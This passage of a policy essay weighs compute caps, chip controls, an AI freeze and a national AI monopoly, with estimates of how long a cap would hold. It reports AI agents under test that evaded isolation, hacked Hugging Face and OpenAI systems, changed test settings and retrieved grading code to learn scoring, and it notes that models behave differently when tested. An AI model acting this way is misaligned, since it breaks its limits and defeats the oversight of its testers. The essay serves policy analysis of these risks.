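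Chinese companies have found other ways to get chips. Quartz (2026) reported that some may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that such subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, also describes smuggling and the remote use of foreign computers. Smuggled chips would make a later cap especially hard to enforce because they leave no formal records for inspectors to follow.

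The rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 may slow Chinese developers more. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would improve its models at half its old pace. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors, only two months more than the average gap since 2023. The rule is too new for anyone to know its real effect.

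A freeze would also make the chip controls less useful. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Chinese companies have to keep up with that growth as long as American companies keep developing better models. If the Americans stopped, Chinese companies would need only enough chips to match a fixed model, and better methods would reduce that number every year.

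Large data centres are also fairly easy to control, because most of the world's AI computing power is in a few of them. But the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and governments may refuse to let anyone count the chips at their military sites. A government that expected a cap could stockpile chips beforehand. Developers may eventually be able to train a dangerous model across many small sites, and Barnett notes that leading AI companies still publish research on how to do this efficiently.

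### Weights, methods and people

A thief who takes a model's weights can end the lead immediately. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. RAND has defined five levels of security for weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a state requires the fourth or fifth. A freeze would make the weights harder to protect, because a stolen model would stay valuable as long as the freeze lasted.

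A rival can also copy some of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. But the controls can also limit distillation, since IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that doing it on a large scale still takes a lot of computing power.

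American companies have become better at blocking distillation. A person familiar with Z.ai's plans told The Business Times that the American companies' safeguards were partly why Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late. A government with a monopoly could go further and close its models to the public, but it would then lose most of the income and practical benefit the models bring.

Methods are harder to contain than chips because they spread through publications and job changes. Barnett sees an advantage for a government in how relatively few people can advance the frontier. Another government would find it hard to hire many of them in secret. But an American freeze would leave these people without frontier work at home, and foreign companies could recruit them openly. CSET's *US crackdown threat could shake out China’s ‘distillation’ AI copycats* (2026) says Chinese-born researchers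 play a critical role in American AI. Some of them might return to China. To prevent this, Washington would have to restrict where people may work, a much harsher step than licensing chips.

### How long a cap on computing power would hold

If governments capped training compute everywhere, a developer who wanted to evade the cap would have to use whatever chips were outside official control. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes R times as much compute as anyone can gather there, and that algorithmic progress divides the requirement by g every year. After t years the requirement is R/gᵗ times what is available. The cap stops working when that ratio falls to 1, so it holds for

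t = ln R / ln g years.

Barnett cites estimates of g that range from 3 to 60.

| Compute needed, relative to what is available outside control (R) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 times | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

Stricter control of chips would prolong the cap less than slowing research would. If inspectors found nine-tenths of the hidden chips, R would be ten times larger, but the cap would last only 2.1 years longer at g = 3 and about seven months longer at g = 60. At R = 1,000, cutting g from 10 to 3 would more than double the life of the cap.

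The same formula gives a rough check on the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With R = 10, algorithmic progress alone would close the gap in 2.1 years at g = 3, or in one year at g = 10. Chinese developers have usually needed about seven months to catch up. Either algorithms improve more than tenfold a year, or the developers also gained from distillation and from adding chips. The comparison is loose, because a company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

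The formula leaves out several things that could shorten the time. If the hidden computing power doubled every year, the cap in the example with R = 1,000 and g = 3 would last 3.9 years instead of 6.3. A new training method could suddenly reduce the computing power needed, and a thief could avoid training by stealing a finished model. Developers can also get more out of a weaker model by letting it work longer on each problem.

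Other factors left out of the estimate could make the lead last longer. Researchers test new methods on chips, so a cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, and a ban on some research could slow it further. Some methods that save compute in very large training runs may not help in small hidden runs. The biggest uncertainty is R, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

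### A cap for the United States, China and everyone else

Scher and colleagues propose a cap that would bind every country, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would start at one hundredth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute, and training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about five times. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows where the danger starts and because better methods will make models of any given size more capable.

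Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, outside a monitored data centre. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. At half its theoretical speed, a cluster of this size performs about 5 × 10²³ operations a year, so a cheat with only one would need two years to reach the ban's threshold. But it would pass the lower threshold in about a week, so the approval rule would be hard to enforce on small clusters.

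Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored chips, and engineers would try to build tamper-resistant devices that show whether a chip is training a model or only running one. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier, and governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers.

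Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would end the United States' technological lead, hurt the AI industry and possibly expose secrets to inspectors. They thought the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that governments lacked the political will to adopt it.

Verification would be one of the main obstacles. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite their deep distrust of each other. But AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, because a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are computing. If monitoring proved unreliable, governments could switch the chips off and let rivals check that the power was off, but the owners would then lose the use of their existing models too.

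China might also object that the cap favoured the United States. American companies could keep running closed models better than anything China had, while Chinese companies could not lawfully train models to match them. China might still accept the cap if it thought its companies would otherwise fall further behind, or if it came to fear the next generation of models as much as MIRI does.

### How governments could lose the option

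Barnett, who also works at MIRI, lists fifteen developments that could make such a cap much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI methods, or more capability from running models longer; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can spread and survive on its own |
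| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; a shift in world politics, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to allow inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

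Barnett considers five developments almost impossible to reverse, and all of them involve methods or models, which people can copy. A government can at least search for chips it has lost. One of the five is creating a dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it, because nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that monopolized frontier AI and then promised to delete its best model would have the same difficulty convincing its rivals.

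The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and he concedes that nobody can tell in advance when any of these developments will go too far. He therefore wants governments to act early by tracking chips, building location checks into new ones and limiting chip production to a few producers. He also wants small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Governments could do this without stopping any training. They would pay some of the cost before knowing whether they would ever want a cap, and the same records would help them watch their own companies and citizens more closely.

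### Whether AI is easier to cap than encryption

The best argument that a cap on AI could work is that a frontier training run needs thousands of chips from a few suppliers. The 40-bit limit on encryption failed partly because anyone with an ordinary computer could write or copy a stronger program. Building a rival chip industry is slow, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Pakistan was able to start building centrifuges from stolen drawings, but nobody has built an advanced chip factory that way.

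A cap on training compute could lose its effect faster than a cap on key length. A key of fixed length became 1,000 times easier to break every 15 years at the 1990s pace of computing progress. The compute needed to train an AI model of a given capability falls by the same factor in 6.3 years, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites.

Automated AI research could shorten a frozen lead further. A cap on training would still allow existing models to run, and a model that can do the work of AI researchers could find better training methods. If such research raised g from 3 to 10, a cap that would otherwise last 6.3 years would last three. Limits on human researchers would do little to prevent this, so inspectors would have to check how people used existing models as well as what they trained.

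Supporters of a cap can answer that automated researchers also need chips for their experiments, and that most of the world's chips are in large data centres that inspectors could watch. This answer holds only while the model doing the research stays in those data centres. If someone steals or publishes its weights, people could run it on clusters too small for inspectors to find. A cap is therefore much more likely to work if governments impose it before such a model exists. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement thought that the leading companies might already be close to building one.

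## What a monopoly and a freeze would do for safety

Giving up even a lead of less than a year could be worthwhile if the time made AI safer. Whether it did would depend on what the government achieved. It could monopolize frontier AI and keep improving it, join other countries in a freeze without a monopoly, achieve both a monopoly and a freeze, or try and fail. These outcomes carry different dangers, and some arguments for one count against another.

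### What the time would be for

People who want a slowdown mostly want time for alignment research, and the break-ins of July 2026 showed how much of that work remains. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents built on others' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change test settings and retrieve private grading code.

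*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Developers have to measure success in training by some proxy, such as a test score, and a capable model may raise the score in ways nobody wanted. Trainers can see what the model did but often not why, and many current models can recognize tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

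Some of the repairs are ordinary engineering, such as isolating agents properly, and OpenAI resumed training after two weeks. Learning what a model will do when it thinks it is unobserved is much harder, and nobody knows how long that will take. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a government project track whether fixes for deception and score-chasing keep working as models grow. If they do, alignment is probably easier than people fear, but if not, the project should consider stopping.

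A freeze would give researchers a fixed set of models to study. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) warns that control methods may not carry over to systems that are many times more capable. An extra year with today's models would therefore reduce the dangers of those models most, and it is uncertain how much it would help with their successors.

### A monopoly without a freeze

With several developers, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and the mistakes are independent. With n developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one developer and 40% for ten. If five of the ten are American and the government merges them into one project, six developers remain and the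 chance falls to 26%. A national monopoly therefore provides only part of the benefit of having a single developer worldwide. It provides none if all the developers use similar methods and would make the same mistake.

Merging companies also removes some reasons to be careful. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Forethought expects one project to reduce racing in the West, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also limit racing between companies without merging them.

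Security is a better argument for a single project. A single project could have the government's best protection, and there would be fewer systems to defend. But thieves would want its weights more and try to steal them sooner, and a project with enough staff and buildings could have as many weak points as the companies it replaced. Forethought thinks centralization would protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which is highly skilled and would try harder. It also sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, though it cautions that its note was not written by security experts.

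They tentatively conclude that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. Seizing control of a country normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. A single project could more easily keep its best system to itself, because no competitor would be selling something similar. Its leaders could also train the system to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outside experts would be able to find out.

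Katzke and Futerman have the same worry, but they start from military power. If an AI system could defeat foreign armies, the few people controlling it would have the same advantage over everybody else in their own country. They think such a system would have to follow constitutional principles, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Better alignment would not be enough, since an AI that reliably obeyed its operators would also help them stage a coup. A coup could also make losing control of the AI more likely, because the plotters would have to give it wide authority and hide it from anyone who could check its behaviour.

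Supporters of a public project can reply that it could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and that Congress could limit its right to make money or lobby. Forethought has considered such safeguards and doubts they would last. With no rivals to take its customers, a monopolist that broke a promise to share its models would answer only to the government, which might itself be partly responsible for the breach.

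This verdict also depends on how one ranks the risks. The note puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could accept everything in the note about coups and still prefer a monopoly if it made misalignment less likely. According to the note, it probably wouldn't, because China would probably speed up in response.

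Secrecy would make mistakes harder to catch. The public learned of the July break-ins partly because the agents had attacked another company, and METR could then examine what happened. A classified project might have hidden a similar failure from both the public and METR. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe studied the early nuclear years and found that secrecy can badly damage an organization's own deliberations as well as its rivals' trust.

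Hastings-Woodhouse proposes substitutes for outside criticism within the project. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage, separately from the people responsible for reducing it. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously. Urgent warnings would go through a special channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These measures would help leaders who want to hear bad news, but they would do much less against leaders who want to hide it, because nearly everyone involved would work for the same government.

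The economist Carl Benedikt Frey objects in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that central control stifles discovery. He contrasts the Soviet Union's early success in space, where it put up the first satellite and the first man, with its later failure in computing. He argues that central planners can organize work towards a known goal but do badly when nobody knows which approach will succeed. Decentralized firms in Silicon Valley could try many approaches, and American antitrust cases against IBM and AT&T opened the market to new firms. Some of his evidence about AI is out of date, such as a low score by language models on one reasoning test, but his historical argument doesn't depend on that evidence.

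Central control could make the project less inventive and so slow alignment research, which is itself a search for an unknown method. That would be a drawback even for someone who wants AI to slow down, because the extra time was meant for that research. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this danger by giving each approach its own team. That is better than relying on one approach, but every team would still depend on the same leaders for money and computing power.

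### How rivals would respond

A national monopoly leaves foreign developers in the race, and their governments would have to decide how to react. Katzke and Futerman respond to the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. That argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that if both assumptions are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the project.

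The United States could avoid that risk if China didn't understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to hide the project, but the data centres would be too large to conceal. It could also avoid the risk if China were close enough to expect to win, but then the United States would have no spare time for safety. Spying makes the choice worse, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to use force if it can't.

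They conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma but a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Their illustration gives one government these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine, about 11%. On these numbers, both governments would do best to keep an agreement even if inspectors missed a lot of cheating.

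The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to what a government expects to gain by racing alone. If that value were 9, the government would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would not race, and above 10 no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they think even the winner would face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. President Trump's promise never to stifle AI's growth suggests he would set it much higher. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such models show what governments should do if they believe the danger is large, but many leaders do not believe it is.

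*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects both a monopoly and a voluntary moratorium. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a moratorium to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and nobody could verify that they had stopped developing them. They expect a monopoly to fail because rivals would sabotage it. A Manhattan Project for AI would be easy to see from space, and many of its best researchers would be Chinese nationals.

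Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would start with spying and might then quietly corrupt a training run. If that failed, it could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power and, as a last resort, bomb it. Building the data centre underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could postpone superintelligence without a treaty, because no government would expect to finish a project that its rivals feared.

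The threat of sabotage might produce something like a freeze without a monopoly, but only if each side can tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI work and stop it in time. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, although either might do so if it saw the other's AI improving itself very quickly. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to agree to stop developing it.

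A monopoly without a freeze would reduce racing among American companies but give China a stronger reason to race, steal or attack. It would improve safety most if China were too far behind to respond, but on current evidence China is only months behind.

### A freeze without a monopoly

If several countries froze frontier AI together, nobody would have sole control of the best models. Companies could still compete to make existing models more useful, and outsiders could still test them. This would avoid much of the danger of a coup but leave many more places where someone could cheat.

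Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about detecting cheating. They think arms control works best when inspectors can tell the military and civilian versions of a technology apart, and when a country's economy does not yet depend on that technology. In December 2024, they expected a superintelligence project to meet both conditions because it would need enormous data centres built for the purpose. The most capable models now come from companies that sell them to the public, so the same work can produce a better commercial product and a step towards superintelligence. The largest training runs are still visible, but their purpose is harder to judge.

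A government could also stop AI development in public and continue it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Barnett notes that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, which makes an agreement harder even if no secret work exists. Secretly recruiting the few people who can advance the frontier would be hard, but a government would need them less if AI could do research.

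A freeze would also postpone benefits. Like the export limits on encryption in the 1990s, it could leave ordinary users less protected, especially if attackers ignored it. If nearly everyone obeyed it, a freeze might help defenders by giving them time to fix the flaws that existing models can find.

The loss of medical benefits is harder to avoid. Barnett would let people keep using existing models and allow some training for narrow, safe purposes, which could include medicine. This would preserve many benefits, but not those that need a more capable general model. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. If that is right, a one-year freeze could postpone about ten years of ordinary progress.

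A rough calculation shows how much a freeze would have to reduce the risk of human extinction to make up for the lives lost to slower AI progress. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a year of faster progress would save a tenth of them, or six million people. With about eight billion people alive, a one-year freeze would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by about one in 1,300. People who think extinction is a serious possibility will easily accept that a freeze would do this, but those who doubt it would reduce the risk at all will see six million deaths with no benefit. The calculation includes only people alive today, and including future generations would favour the freeze much more strongly.

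### The jump when a freeze ends

Chip factories and researchers may keep working during a freeze, so the first training run afterwards could be far larger than the last one before it. AI researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. Suppose that each year the chips available to a developer double and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third, the slowest such improvement that Barnett cites. After a freeze of t years, the developer could start a run with 6ᵗ times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods).

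| Length of freeze | Chips double each year; methods improve threefold | Chips double each year; research limits cut the improvement to 1.5 times | No new chips; methods improve 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 times | 3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | 36 times | 9 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 years | About 7,800 times | 243 times | 7.6 times |

The danger is that developers would reach in one step a level of capability they would have reached gradually without the freeze, skipping the intermediate models that might have given warning. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's safety framework required new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. A 36-fold jump in effective compute would pass about five of OpenAI's checkpoints at once.

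The jump would probably be smaller in practice. The freeze would slow the search for better methods, and a large run takes months. Governments could reduce the jump further by limiting chip production or by lifting the cap gradually. If inspectors let effective compute double every three months, with tests at each step, a 36-fold increase would take almost 16 months. A gradual increase would work only if developers everywhere followed the same schedule. Otherwise the end of the freeze would start a new race, with more chips than before and perhaps without a clear leader.

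The overhang is a reason to plan the end of a freeze before it begins. It isn't a decisive argument against freezing, because researchers could use the time well. But a long freeze with no limits on chips or research would be more dangerous to end than a short one.

### A monopoly and a freeze together

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for getting far ahead and then slowing down. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could use part of that lead to work on alignment when AI began to improve itself. The country could then use its strong position to set up international safety rules.

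In principle, a monopolist with no close rival could stop without fear of being overtaken, and only one organization would have to agree. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could achieve this, because China would have to let the project succeed without attacking it, and Washington would then have to care enough about alignment to spend the time on it. Forethought adds that if a government created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even with a larger lead.

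A successful freeze would also be dangerous, because nobody else could lawfully build a model as good as the government's and a small group might keep its advantage for as long as the freeze lasted. The group could cite safety as a reason never to let anyone catch up. If it continued its own work in secret, no competitor would have the knowledge to expose it.

Giving the public access to the frozen model would reduce this advantage but also make misuse easier. Forethought suggests a compromise. The central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, and would share models close to its best with several companies that adapt and sell them. During a freeze, those companies could gradually get nearly everything the government had. The government would then hold little exclusive power, so the policy would be more like a shared freeze than a lasting monopoly.

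A monopoly followed by a freeze could be the safest outcome if the holder were trustworthy and really stopped, but no other arrangement depends as much on the character of whoever controls the AI. When one company in a competitive market makes a mistake, others can respond, but there might be nobody able to respond if a worldwide monopolist abused its power.

### A failed attempt

A government could centralize AI and still lose its monopoly, for example because China caught up or stole the weights. It would then have put its developers under the control of a few officials and alarmed its rival without gaining the time it wanted. An attack on the project could lead to a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues consider extreme escalation the typical result of an American superintelligence project, but no such project has yet tested their judgment.

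A freeze could fail because some developers never stopped or a government left the agreement. Less careful developers would then have moved ahead while careful ones paused. Governments that discovered the cheating might restart in a hurry and skip their own tests. The break-even calculation would also look much worse, since people would have given up the benefits of better AI for little safety.

Even a failed freeze could leave behind a register of chips, working inspection methods and several months of alignment research, so failure would not always make things worse. Barnett points out that slowing or steering AI takes mostly the same monitoring as halting it, so governments could reuse that monitoring for a more modest agreement. A failed monopoly would leave less that other countries could use, and the officials who gained power from it might not give that power up.

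### Who inspects, who restarts and who takes part

Who has the right to inspect matters because different inspectors look for different things. Independent scientists could check whether models behave safely, and courts or legislators could check whether officials were using them to gain power at home. Neither group would necessarily convince Beijing that the United States had stopped development, so rival governments would need their own access.

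The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that arms control is rare largely because such access must show inspectors enough to detect cheating but not so much that they learn how to defeat the other side. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the rival followed the rules. Both governments would first have to trust that system, which is difficult while AI agents still tamper with tests.

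Someone also has to decide when training may resume. If a president alone could end the freeze, it might last only until the next crisis or election. If any one participant could block a restart forever, countries that expected large gains from AI would be reluctant to join. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a project would have to show that the next stage is safe before going on, and its expert board could refuse. The experts would need access to the evidence. They would also need secure jobs, or the government could replace them until it got the answer it wanted. Telling other countries in advance would make a restart less alarming.

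Accounting for rivals changes the calculation most. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the US government thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, but holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds it, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with survival would build it. If an agreement with China cut the chance of China building it to 5%, that government would hold back, even though its own technology was no safer.

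A shared project is one way to include other countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines whether governments should develop AGI together. It considers Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites as a commercial service, as one model. The researchers discuss membership and voting rules for a coalition led by the United States in Forethought's podcast on the series. Allied members could inspect the work and might vote against a reckless decision. But if China stayed outside, it could see the coalition as an American monopoly with partners, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

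Countries could begin cooperating on safety without any of these arrangements. Rendall and colleagues recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorization. The United States benefited because a stolen or accidentally launched Soviet weapon would have threatened Americans too. A country that found a better way to keep AI agents from breaking out of test environments would have a similar reason to share it. But some alignment methods also make AI more useful, so sharing them would help a rival compete.
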